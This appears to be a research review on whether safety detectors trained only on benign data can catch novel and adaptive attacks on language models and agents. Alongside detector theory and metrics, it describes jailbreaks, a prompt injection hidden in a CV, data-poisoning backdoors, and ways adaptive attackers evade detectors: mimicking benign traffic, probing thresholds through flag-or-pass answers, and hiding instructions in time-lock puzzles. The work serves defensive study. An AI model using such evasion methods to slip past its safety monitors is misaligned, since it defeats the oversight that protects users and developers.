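# Can safety detectors trained only on benign data generalize to adaptive attackers?

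## What it means to train a detector without attacks

A safety detector is a component that developers add to an AI system to catch misuse. It computes a score from an input, or from the model's internal activity as it processes that input, and flags the input when the score passes a set level. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models (LLMs), which generate text, and agents, which are LLMs that can also use tools such as a web browser or an email client. Developers usually train a detector on examples of both attacks and ordinary use.

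Benign-only training means fitting a detector on harmless data, without any examples of attacks. Developers rely on an attack either looking unlike that data or containing something the detector has already learned to find through a related harmless task. This approach is appealing because nobody can collect examples of an attack that does not exist yet. One concern is that attackers can also find out what counts as harmless.

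### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) divide a jailbreak into an exploit, the text that gets around the refusal, and a payload, the harmful request itself. The most popular entry on one jailbreak-sharing site in June 2023 told ChatGPT to play a version of itself in "Developer Mode" and left a blank at the end for the payload. A jailbreak detector scores the user's prompt before the model answers. It can also work on the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input.

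In a prompt injection, an attacker diverts a model from its user's task by hiding instructions in material the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter's prompt is harmless, so checking it would not reveal the attack. The detector has to check the text that a tool returns (the CV, an email, a web page) before the model reads it.

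A backdoor is a behavior planted in the model itself that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code until a prompt contains one odd phrase, and then insert a security flaw. Planting a backdoor may require only a small amount of training data. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report joint work in which 250 malicious training documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic, a partner in that work, notes that these were simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. A prompt that contains a trigger can look innocent, so backdoor detectors often monitor the model's activations instead of text.

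### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector flags inputs that score above a threshold, and every error rate depends on where the developer sets it. Suppose five benign prompts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and four attacks score 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With the threshold at 0.65, the detector flags three of the four attacks and none of the benign prompts. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of attacks flagged, is 75%, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of benign inputs flagged, is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 makes the detector flag all four attacks but also one benign prompt, which raises TPR to 100% and FPR to 20%.

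Two other measures do not depend on the developer's choice of threshold. AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, the attack scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairs of one attack and one benign prompt, so the AUROC is 0.95. FPR@95 is the false positive rate when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of attacks. With only four attacks, the threshold must catch all of them, which also flags one of the five benign prompts, so FPR@95 is 20%.

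A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 is still useless in most products if its FPR is 20%. If one request in a thousand is an attack, the detector flags about 200 harmless requests for each attack. Developers who deploy detectors account for this. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's work on probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. When they chose thresholds, they weighted false alarms on everyday prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

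### What "no attack data" can mean

Researchers use this description, or something close to it, for designs that differ a good deal in what they take from the attacker's side.

The strictest design trains only on benign text. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) fitted a detector of this type on about 40,000 safe prompts. Such a detector is a one-class classifier, a model that learns a boundary around a single class of examples and rejects whatever falls outside. It gives each input an anomaly score, which measures how much the input differs from the benign training data. This design assumes that attacks are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different source or distribution than the training data.

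A looser design adds plainly harmful requests as reference points, but no jailbreaks. "How do I build a bomb?" is a harmful request that a well-trained model refuses; a jailbreak is whatever someone wraps around that question to get an answer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference points from benign prompts and from public lists of harmful requests such as AdvBench. A defender who does this knows nothing about the jailbreaks but quite a lot about the requests inside them, which is an advantage over using benign text alone.

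Another approach is to train a model on a proxy task, a harmless task chosen because a model that does it well should also detect attacks. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) used 4,000 non-malicious samples to train a model to mark any words in a tool's output that give instructions to an AI. This is ordinary supervised learning, with a label on every piece of text and no anomaly score. The method assumes that an injection must contain an instruction.

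Published comparisons tend not to distinguish between these designs. A table by Zhang and colleagues lists 7 of 20 jailbreak detectors, including their own, as needing no jailbreak training data. Those 7 include detectors both with and without harmful reference points.

Setting the threshold can also require attacks. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks, and a defender with only benign data could not find that threshold. Such a defender can fix the false positive rate instead. When Zhang and colleagues tested existing detectors, they set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 benign prompts and then measured the TPR, which is closer to how a benign-only detector would run in practice.

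### Why leave the attacks out

One reason to train a detector without attacks is that attacks change. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries dated February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by the same problem, that new methods keep appearing after a defense is in place. For prompt injection, David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase without limit.

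The drift that Piet and colleagues measured was slow, though, and easy to correct. Each week they retrained the detector on new traffic, using its own predictions as labels, which cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Gradual change alone is therefore a weak argument for training without attack examples. But their data covered only general-purpose jailbreaks written by people, and they say that self-labelling fails when an attack is completely new.

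The other reason is that attack datasets are narrow, and the evidence for this is stronger. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The datasets included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, along with ordinary prompts and business email. Such probes are usually tested on a random share held back from every dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, this gave an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which holds out each dataset in turn and tests on it after training on the rest. AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points on a 100-point scale.

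For six datasets, Fomin could also directly compare accuracy with and without training samples from the same source, though the two columns of results use different numbers of samples.

| Dataset | Content | Same source in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, with benign text | 94.5% | 69.1% |
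| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, with benign text | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary business email | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Context manipulation, with benign text | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Overridden instructions, with benign text | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The variation between sources may be more worrying than the average. With the source left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool responses, but 42.8% of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. On a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, the probe caught 0% of InjecAgent. A developer who looked only at the standard test would not have seen any of these differences.

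Fomin's explanation is that a probe can learn to recognize the dataset instead of the attack. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign text, so for those, the source alone determines the label. A separate classifier identified a sample's source from the same activations 89.1% of the time. But Fomin does not claim to have proved the cause. Deleting the features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the AUROC, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

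Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found something similar with much narrower training data, using one benign and one malicious dataset per probe. Accuracy was above 98% on samples from those datasets and between 0% and 43% on AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers then rewrote malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts correctly, apparently because they had learned how malicious prompts are phrased.

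Broader training data helps, up to a point. Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench when only AdvBench was missing from training. When Fomin removed both datasets of plainly harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Much of the probe's success came from training on a dataset similar to the test set.

This also helps explain an apparently conflicting result. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model as a classifier, withholding one jailbreak strategy at a time, and it still caught 92% to 100% of the jailbreaks that used the withheld strategy. But the withheld strategies came from the same collections as the training data, and three of the five were near variants of each other. The classifier most often missed the most distinct strategy, an appeal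 to the target model's ethics. New strategies from a familiar source seem much easier to catch than attacks from a new source.

Commercial and open guardrail models, which are LLMs that companies train to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, show the same weakness. Young (2025) tested ten of them in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% on 145 newly written ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's score fell by only 6.5 points. Young suspects that public test prompts had leaked into training data. That is plausible, but the new prompts may just have been harder, since many were disguised as business or research requests.

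None of this shows that benign-only training does better. Benign datasets are narrow too. When Fomin left the Enron emails out of training, the probe flagged 17.4% of them, even though they are ordinary office emails. A detector that flags whatever differs from its benign examples is, if anything, more exposed to this problem, because it has no attack examples from which to learn which differences matter.

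### New attacks and adaptive attackers

A dataset left out of training is new to the detector, but testing on it is still a static test because its attacks were not designed to beat that detector. Fomin notes that a classifier with a small gap between the two kinds of testing may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it. Piet and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who is unaware of the detector or does not adjust to it.

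An adaptive attacker knows the detector's design or training objective, or can query it, and changes the attack accordingly. Let s(x) be the detector's score for an input x, and t the threshold. For a new but fixed attack, the inputs come from some distribution Q that does not depend on s, and the TPR is the share of Q with s(x) above t. An adaptive attacker acts after s and t are fixed, and looks for any x that achieves the goal with s(x) at or below t. A high TPR on Q is little evidence that no such x exists. If a detector catches 99 of 100 versions of an attack, its TPR on that fixed set is 99%, but an attacker who finds the remaining version can use it every time.

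TPR alone is a poor measure of adaptive attacks because they have to work on the model as well as pass the detector. The evasion success rate is the share of attempts that do both. Zhang and colleagues, who assume an attacker with full access to the model and the detector, calculate it as the attack's success rate multiplied by (1 − TPR). If an attack works on the model 80% of the time and the detector flags 75% of attempts, the evasion success rate is 20%, provided the detector flags working attempts as often as failed ones.

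A detector can improve on new kinds of input without improving against adaptive attackers, as Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini shows. They trained their probes on attacks, but only in short prompts. A standard probe then missed 88% of attacks inside very long prompts, while a redesigned one missed 3%. When another model rewrote prompts to disguise harmful requests, the standard probe missed 43% and the redesigned one 42%. Those rewrites were not tuned to either probe, so this was a milder test than an adaptive attacker would pose. Kramár and colleagues conclude overall that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

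Training without attacks removes one known cause of failure on new attacks, since there are no attack examples whose style a detector could mistake for the attack itself. But it could be a handicap against an adaptive attacker, because someone who knows that the detector passes whatever resembles ordinary traffic can try to make an attack resemble it. We therefore need to know how much detectors trained on harmless data catch when the attack is new, and how much of that they still catch once the attacker knows how the developers trained them.

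## How a boundary is learned from benign examples alone

A detector trained only on benign data usually learns a region that contains most benign inputs, say 99% of them, and flags everything outside it. This sets the false positive rate at 1%. The true positive rate is the fraction of attacks that fall outside the region, and the benign data contain no information about that.

### The smallest region that holds most benign inputs

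Many different regions each contain 99% of benign inputs. Le Lan and Dinh point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020) that even a bell curve has infinitely many regions containing 95% of the probability. A developer could keep the middle, cut off one tail, or cut out a narrow strip at the peak.

The standard choice is the smallest region that holds a share 1 − α of benign inputs, where α is the FPR. This region consists of every x where p(x), the density of benign data (probability per unit of volume), exceeds the level that gives this share. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls it a density level set. The reasoning is that benign inputs cluster together while anomalies are spread thinly, so a small region should let few anomalies in.

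But "smallest" depends on how one measures size. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) makes this choice explicit with a reference distribution μ, which assigns a size to every region. The density of benign data relative to μ, h(x), is how many times as common x is among benign inputs as under μ. The detector flags x when h(x) is at or below a level ρ.

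Suppose 90% of benign prompts are plain English, 9% are computer code and 1% are encoded text. If μ is uniform over the three types, h is 2.7 for English, 0.27 for code and 0.03 for encoded text, so encoded text is the most anomalous. If the benign data stay the same but μ puts 20% on English, 79% on code and 1% on encoded text, h is 4.5 for English, 0.11 for code and 1 for encoded text, so code is the most anomalous.

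### The unstated guess about attacks

The reference distribution does the same job as a set of attack examples. Imagine a stream of inputs in which a share 1/(1+ρ) comes from the benign distribution and the remaining ρ/(1+ρ) comes from μ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x from this stream is benign is

h(x) / (h(x) + ρ),

which is above one half exactly when h(x) is above ρ. The best classifier for separating benign inputs from μ therefore accepts exactly the level set. Steinwart and colleagues also prove that the two problems stay equivalent when solved approximately: as a classifier's error approaches the lowest possible, the region it accepts approaches the level set, and the reverse holds too. A developer can therefore sample artificial points from μ, label them as anomalies and train an ordinary classifier.

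Most one-class methods do not state μ explicitly. Several popular ones, including nearest-neighbour density estimates and mixtures of Gaussians (bell curves in many dimensions), implicitly use a uniform μ, which amounts to assuming that attacks are equally likely everywhere. This is an odd assumption for text, because almost every random string is gibberish, whereas an attack has to be something a model can read and act on.

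It is less clear whether the one-class support vector machine, described below, assumes uniform anomalies. Steinwart and colleagues note that it does not use μ, while *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) lists it among the methods that implicitly make this assumption. The disagreement matters little here, because any region a detector accepts is a good choice against some distributions of attacks and a bad one against others.

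If the aim is to catch attacks, the ideal μ is the distribution of attacks. Steinwart and colleagues write that a developer who doesn't know this distribution has to guess both μ and ρ, and a wrong guess limits how well the detector can do. A detector may therefore estimate its level set almost perfectly and still perform badly on real attacks. They compared four detectors on 11,664 hourly records of one computer's outgoing network traffic, with uniform random points as the anomalies. Their classifier and a mixture of Gaussians did much better than a one-class support vector machine at nearly every setting. Because the anomalies were random points, the experiment did not measure how many intrusions any of the four would catch.

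Artificial anomalies can work much better when they more closely approximate the background distribution. Uniform noise is a poor choice in high dimensions because filling the space takes an enormous number of points. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that deep image detectors do not seem to have this problem when the artificial anomalies are natural images.

### The main methods and their scores

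A one-class support vector machine (SVM) maps each input x to a vector φ(x) and looks for a flat boundary that separates the benign examples from the origin by as wide a margin as possible. With n benign examples, it minimizes

½‖w‖² − b + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ b − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w sets the direction of the boundary, b sets its distance from the origin (up to scale), and ξᵢ is the penalty for leaving example i on the wrong side. The anomaly score is b − w·φ(x), and the detector flags positive scores. The parameter ν caps the share of training examples outside the boundary, so it works as a target FPR. Developers usually use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, instead of computing φ directly. The detector then accepts inputs that are similar enough to a weighted set of benign examples.

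Support vector data description draws a sphere instead of a flat boundary. It looks for the center c and radius R that minimize

R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The score is ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R², the squared distance from the center minus the squared radius of the sphere. With the widely used Gaussian kernel, this method and the one-class SVM give the same boundary.

Mahalanobis distance is simpler. The developer computes the mean m and the covariance matrix Σ of the benign data (how much each pair of features varies together) and scores an input by

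(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m).

The squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared distance from the mean after rescaling the data to have the same variance in every direction. A small move in a direction where benign inputs hardly vary counts as much as a large move in a direction where they vary widely. The method fits a single Gaussian, so it works poorly when benign data form several separate clusters. It also needs a lot of data in high dimensions, because with 1,024 features the covariance matrix Σ has 524,800 distinct entries to estimate.

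A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the benign data. It stores the benign examples and scores an input x by its distance r to the k-th closest one. Since k of the n examples lie within distance r, the density of benign data near x is about k/(nVrᵈ), where d is the number of dimensions and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A larger distance therefore means a lower estimated density. Ganguly and colleagues' Trust The Typical builds its features from nearest neighbours.

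An isolation forest does without distances. To build each tree, it takes a random sample of benign examples, picks a random feature, splits the sample at a random value, and repeats until every example is alone. Unusual inputs tend to end up alone after few splits. The score is

2^(−L(x)/c),

where L(x) is the average number of splits needed to isolate x and c is the average for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 examples. An input isolated after 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 splits scores 0.44. Each split uses a single feature, so the method can miss an input whose features are all ordinary on their own but occur in an odd combination.

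### Why likelihood alone fails

A seemingly more direct method is to train a generative model on benign data and flag new inputs to which it assigns low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this on images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, and it failed badly.

"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports results for Glow, a generative model, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). It measures likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, and the model gave a typical house number roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A detector that flags low likelihood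 would flag the benign photographs before the house numbers. The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.958 against 1.833), and with two other types of generative model. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers the explanation that samples may almost never occur where a distribution is densest. For example, a standard normal distribution in 1,024 dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. Its density is highest at the center, where it is e⁵¹² times the density at distance 32. Yet 99% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.8 from the center, because there is so much more volume at that distance. This shell is the distribution's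 typical set.

In general, the typical set contains the inputs whose surprise, −log p(x), is close to the average surprise H, which is also the entropy of the distribution:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε.

For the standard normal distribution in d dimensions, this becomes ½|‖x‖² − d| ≤ ε. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues applies the same idea to a batch of inputs. It flags the batch if its average surprise differs from the average on the training data by more than ε. The test uses held-out benign data to set ε, so it needs no anomalies. It can flag an input for being too likely, such as an all-black image. That image had the highest density of any input tested on their clothing model, although the model was never observed to generate one.

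The test cannot reliably detect data whose typical set lies inside that of the benign data. This is more likely when the benign data are highly varied, as ordinary traffic to a general-purpose chatbot is, because high entropy makes the typical set large.

Researchers disagree about whether typicality explains the image results. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) raises the possibility that the models are miscalibrated. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2021 paper by Lily Zhang and colleagues rejected the typicality explanation as implausible and argued that tiny errors in the estimated density are enough to cause the failure. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) attributes the failure to simple images, which vary in so few ways that a model can give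 them high density but very little total probability. A detector that measured this simplicity as well as likelihood did much better than one that used likelihood alone.

Le Lan and Dinh raise the more basic objection that density depends on how the data is represented, even with a perfect model. If a reversible transformation stretches the space around a point tenfold, the density there falls to a tenth, though no information about the input has changed. Under weak assumptions, there is always a transformation that makes the density equal everywhere, and then neither likelihood nor typicality can distinguish one input from another. The choice of representation is therefore part of the guess about what counts as anomalous.

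### A worked example in 1,024 dimensions

A detector that combines deviations in every direction into one score can miss a large change in one of them, even when its model of benign data is exactly right. Suppose benign inputs follow the standard normal distribution in 1,024 dimensions, and the detector flags any input whose squared distance from the mean exceeds a threshold. This is a Mahalanobis detector with no estimation error. Attacks follow the same distribution, but shifted by six standard deviations along one direction.

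For benign inputs, the squared distance has a mean of 1,024 and a variance of 2 × 1,024 = 2,048, so its standard deviation is 45.3. An FPR of 1% puts the threshold at about 1,132. For attacks, the shift raises the mean by 6² = 36 to 1,060 and the variance to 2 × (1,024 + 2 × 36) = 2,192, so the standard deviation is 46.8. The threshold is (1,132 − 1,060)/46.8 ≈ 1.54 standard deviations above the attack mean, so the detector flags only about 6% of attacks. Its AUROC is about 0.71, and its FPR@95 is about 81%.

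Now suppose the developer knows the direction of the shift and measures only the coordinate along it. Benign inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there, so a threshold of 2.33 gives the same 1% FPR. Attacks have mean 6, 3.67 standard deviations above the threshold, so this test catches 99.99% of them.

The shift is the same size in both tests. The first one fails because 1,023 other directions add random variation that has nothing to do with the attack. With fewer dimensions, the squared-distance detector does much better at the same 1% FPR:

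| Dimensions | Squared-distance threshold | Share of attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 99.97% |
| 10 | 23.2 | 98% |
| 100 | 135.8 | 49% |
| 1,024 | 1,132 | 6% |

Squared distance is the best possible test for this problem among those that treat all directions alike. The typicality test does slightly worse at the same FPR because some of its false alarms are inputs that are too close to the center. The shift would have to be about 14 standard deviations for squared distance to reach a TPR of 95%.

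The example is relevant to detectors that measure distance in a model's activation space, because language models often have thousands of activations per layer. It shows that a detector can miss an attack that is easy to separate from benign data, and that extra features can make a detector worse. A low true positive rate for an anomaly detector therefore doesn't prove that the activations lack the information needed to find the attack.

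Distance-based detectors may still work on learned representations, because activations are not independent normal variables and an attack may change many of them together. A shift of six standard deviations along each of ten directions adds 360 to the squared distance, and the same detector would then catch more than 99.9% of attacks. Training can also produce a representation in which benign inputs vary little along the directions that matter, so a given shift along them spans more standard deviations. Developers have to measure whether a particular model's activations have these properties.

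A developer also cannot simply discard the unhelpful dimensions, because benign data do not reveal which ones those are. A common way to compress data is to keep the directions in which benign inputs vary most, but this could discard the direction that exposes the attack. Harmful reference requests and proxy tasks can each supply a direction from outside the benign data. However, a test along one direction does not measure shifts at right angles to it. If the attack moved six standard deviations at right angles to the expected direction, the second test would flag 1% of attacks, the same as its false positive rate.

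### When detection is learnable at all

The example assumed that the developer knew the benign distribution exactly. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked what is possible when a detector has to learn that distribution from samples. They call detection learnable if, as the number of samples grows, some algorithm trained only on benign data gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error its type of detector can achieve. The same algorithm has to do this for every pair of benign and out-of-distribution (OOD) data under consideration, at a rate that does not depend on the pair. It also has to work for any share of OOD inputs, since the developer does not know that share.

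Without restrictions on the data, no algorithm can reliably learn the best boundary from benign examples alone, for any detector family that offers a real choice. The main obstacle is overlap, where some inputs can come from either the benign or the out-of-distribution (OOD) distribution. Suppose one region contains 10% of benign inputs and 50% of attacks, and the rest are easy to separate. If attacks make up a share π of all inputs, flagging the region causes errors on 0.1(1 − π) of inputs, and accepting it causes errors on 0.5π. Flagging is better when π is above one sixth, and accepting is better when it is below. The benign training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which rule to use. For one-class detectors based on neural networks or on the standard scores that Fang and colleagues examined, any such overlap makes detection unlearnable.

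A detector may still catch many attacks when the problem is unlearnable, which means only that no algorithm can guarantee the best achievable error. In the example just given, a detector that accepts the shared region catches the other half of the attacks without any false alarms. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that some overlapping cases become learnable under a definition in which the developer knows the attack share in advance. Switching to AUROC, which does not depend on the share, does not remove the problem, because Fang and colleagues later proved similar impossibility results for it.

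Even when benign inputs and attacks don't overlap, a detector may be unable to learn the boundary from benign examples alone. Fang and colleagues showed this for detector families of limited complexity, and Garov and Chaudhuri extended it to detectors of any kind, even when the number of samples needed can vary by case. Any finite set of benign samples is consistent with infinitely many benign distributions. A detector that accepts only what it has seen raises too many false alarms, but accepting anything more risks accepting attacks. In one of their examples, the correct rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except a single point, and no finite benign sample identifies that point.

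If a share π of inputs is out-of-distribution (OOD), no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π) for every pair of non-overlapping benign and OOD distributions. If attacks make up 10% of inputs, this bound is 9%, while a detector that accepts every input has an error of 10%.

Detection becomes learnable when the developer can assume more about the data. The table combines Fang and colleagues' overlap result with the conditions Garov and Chaudhuri worked out.

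| Assumption about benign and OOD data | Learnable from benign data alone? |
|---|---|
| They overlap, and the OOD share is unknown | No, for the one-class detectors described above |
| They do not overlap | Not in general |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and one of them has a density with a known limit on how sharply it changes | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the benign region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | Not in general, in two or more dimensions |
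| The same, and the benign data also have a density | Yes, but nobody can say in advance how many samples are enough |

For the two rows with a known gap or a known limit on the density, a developer also needs to know the benign region's maximum size to calculate a sufficient number of samples in advance.

A gap between benign inputs and attacks gives some support to nearest-neighbour detectors. Suppose no attack lies within distance τ of any benign input. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a benign example will then never accept an attack, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the benign region. However, halving τ can multiply the number of examples needed to cover that region by 2ᵈ in d dimensions, which is infeasible for d = 1,024 unless the benign data vary in far fewer dimensions.

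Fang and colleagues found other conditions under which detection is learnable. One is that the number of possible inputs is finite and the detector is flexible enough to represent almost any boundary. Text of limited length meets the first part, but this helps little in practice because a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 pieces. Another condition applies when there are only finitely many possible benign distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each of them, a single rule is close to the best possible both on the benign data and on every kind of OOD data that might accompany it. This is hard for a safety detector to satisfy because it has to work on attacks nobody has listed. The theorems also treat the OOD distribution as fixed, so they don't cover attackers who choose their inputs after studying the boundary.

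Overlap is a practical concern for safety detectors because the same words can be harmless in one place and an attack in another. "Forward this message to the finance team" is ordinary in an email between colleagues, but it may be a prompt injection in a web page that an AI agent reads while doing another task. A detector cannot separate the two cases from the sentence alone, however much benign data it has, but it may be able to if it also receives the user's request and the source of the text. For one-class detection, Fang and colleagues recommend avoiding overlap where possible. Where it is unavoidable, they suggest dividing the benign data into several labelled classes, and they conjecture that detection then becomes learnable in some special cases.

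## What changes when the attacker knows the training objective

An adaptive attacker looks for an input that achieves the harmful goal and that the detector scores as benign. If G is the set of inputs that achieve the goal and A is the set that the detector passes, then any input in both G and A is a successful attack.

A detector is robust if few harmful inputs can get past it, or if those that can are too hard to find. How much an attack differs from an original input does not matter in itself. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make this point about malware in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, where a modified program only has to keep its harmful behavior and get past the detector.

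### Why past attacks are a poor guide

Most past attacks come from people who had no reason to avoid the detector. A high anomaly score on these attacks may therefore reflect something every attack needs, or only a habit of the people who wrote them. Some early automated jailbreaks contained strings of gibberish, which a filter could catch by measuring how predictable the text was. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that later attacks got past such filters with natural-looking text. Jailbreaks therefore did not need the gibberish that had made the early ones look so unusual.

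The squared-distance detector from the 1,024-dimension example, set to an FPR of 1%, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an attack works whenever its first coordinate is 14, whatever the other 1,023 are. If those others vary as they do in benign inputs, the detector flags about 97.5% of attacks. An attacker who knows that the score is a sum over all coordinates can make the others 10% smaller, and the detector then flags about 0.2%. The harmful coordinate is as extreme as before. (Real attackers write text and cannot set activations one by one, so they have less freedom than this.)

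The developer chooses A, the set of inputs the detector accepts, using only benign data. More varied benign traffic requires a larger A, and shrinking A causes false alarms. The detector is safe if there is a gap between every working attack and all benign inputs, and the same gap makes detection learnable. Benign data alone can't show whether that gap exists.

In some cases, no filter that runs much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* by constructing, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, a language model and a source of harmful prompts that defeat every such filter. The construction uses time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. Each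 harmful instruction is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and it concerns a model built for the purpose, so it does not show that any deployed model behaves this way. It also covers only filters without full access to the model's architecture and weights. It does not rule out a detector that reads activations, because such a detector can use the results of the model's own computation. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters external to the model cannot make it safe.

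### What the attacker may know

An attacker may know the training objective, the detector's weights, or only whether the detector flagged a given input. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's knowledge, goals, and capabilities.

An attacker who knows the training objective knows what kind of input the detector is trained to accept. A one-class classifier accepts inputs that resemble ordinary traffic, and a detector trained to find instructions accepts text that does not read as an instruction. The attacker may also be able to estimate the detector's decision boundary, though not know it exactly, because anyone can collect ordinary text. This is probably a bigger problem for benign-only training than for training on attacks, where the boundary also depends on which attacks the developer collected. The boundary is harder to estimate when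 a company trains on its own private traffic.

An attacker with the weights can compute the score of any input without sending the developer any queries. Carlini and colleagues call this white-box access. A detector that withstands attackers with this access also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

Flag-or-pass answers are the least informative of the three, and an attacker who has nothing else needs many more queries. But they are hard to withhold, because users usually notice when their requests are blocked. If the product also returns the score, the attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the detector flags both versions. An attacker can also combine these kinds of knowledge, for example by reading a paper about the detector and then using flag-or-pass answers to check guesses about the boundary.

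Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system, as with an encryption key. A training objective is not easy to replace, because changing it means building a different detector. An attacker can roughly locate a fixed threshold by collecting enough flag-or-pass answers, so it doesn't qualify either. The detector may use fresh randomness for each input, provided that the attacker in the test knows how the detector generates it.

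Secrecy may still slow an attacker down, but a developer cannot measure by how much or know when it has stopped working. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense, and describe stopping one as the bare minimum.

### Evasion success rate and repeated tries

The evasion success rate is the share of attempts that both work and pass the detector. Zhang and colleagues' shortcut, which multiplies the attack's success rate by 1 − TPR, can be far from the true rate if the detector flags working and failed attempts at different rates. In the earlier example, where 80% of attempts work and the detector flags 75% of all attempts, the shortcut gives 20%. The true rate is 25% if every attempt that passes the detector also works, but only 5% if every failed attempt passes. The lower figure is plausible where disguising an attack also weakens it,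 for instance by making the request unintelligible to the model. A tester can avoid the problem by checking both conditions on every attempt.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

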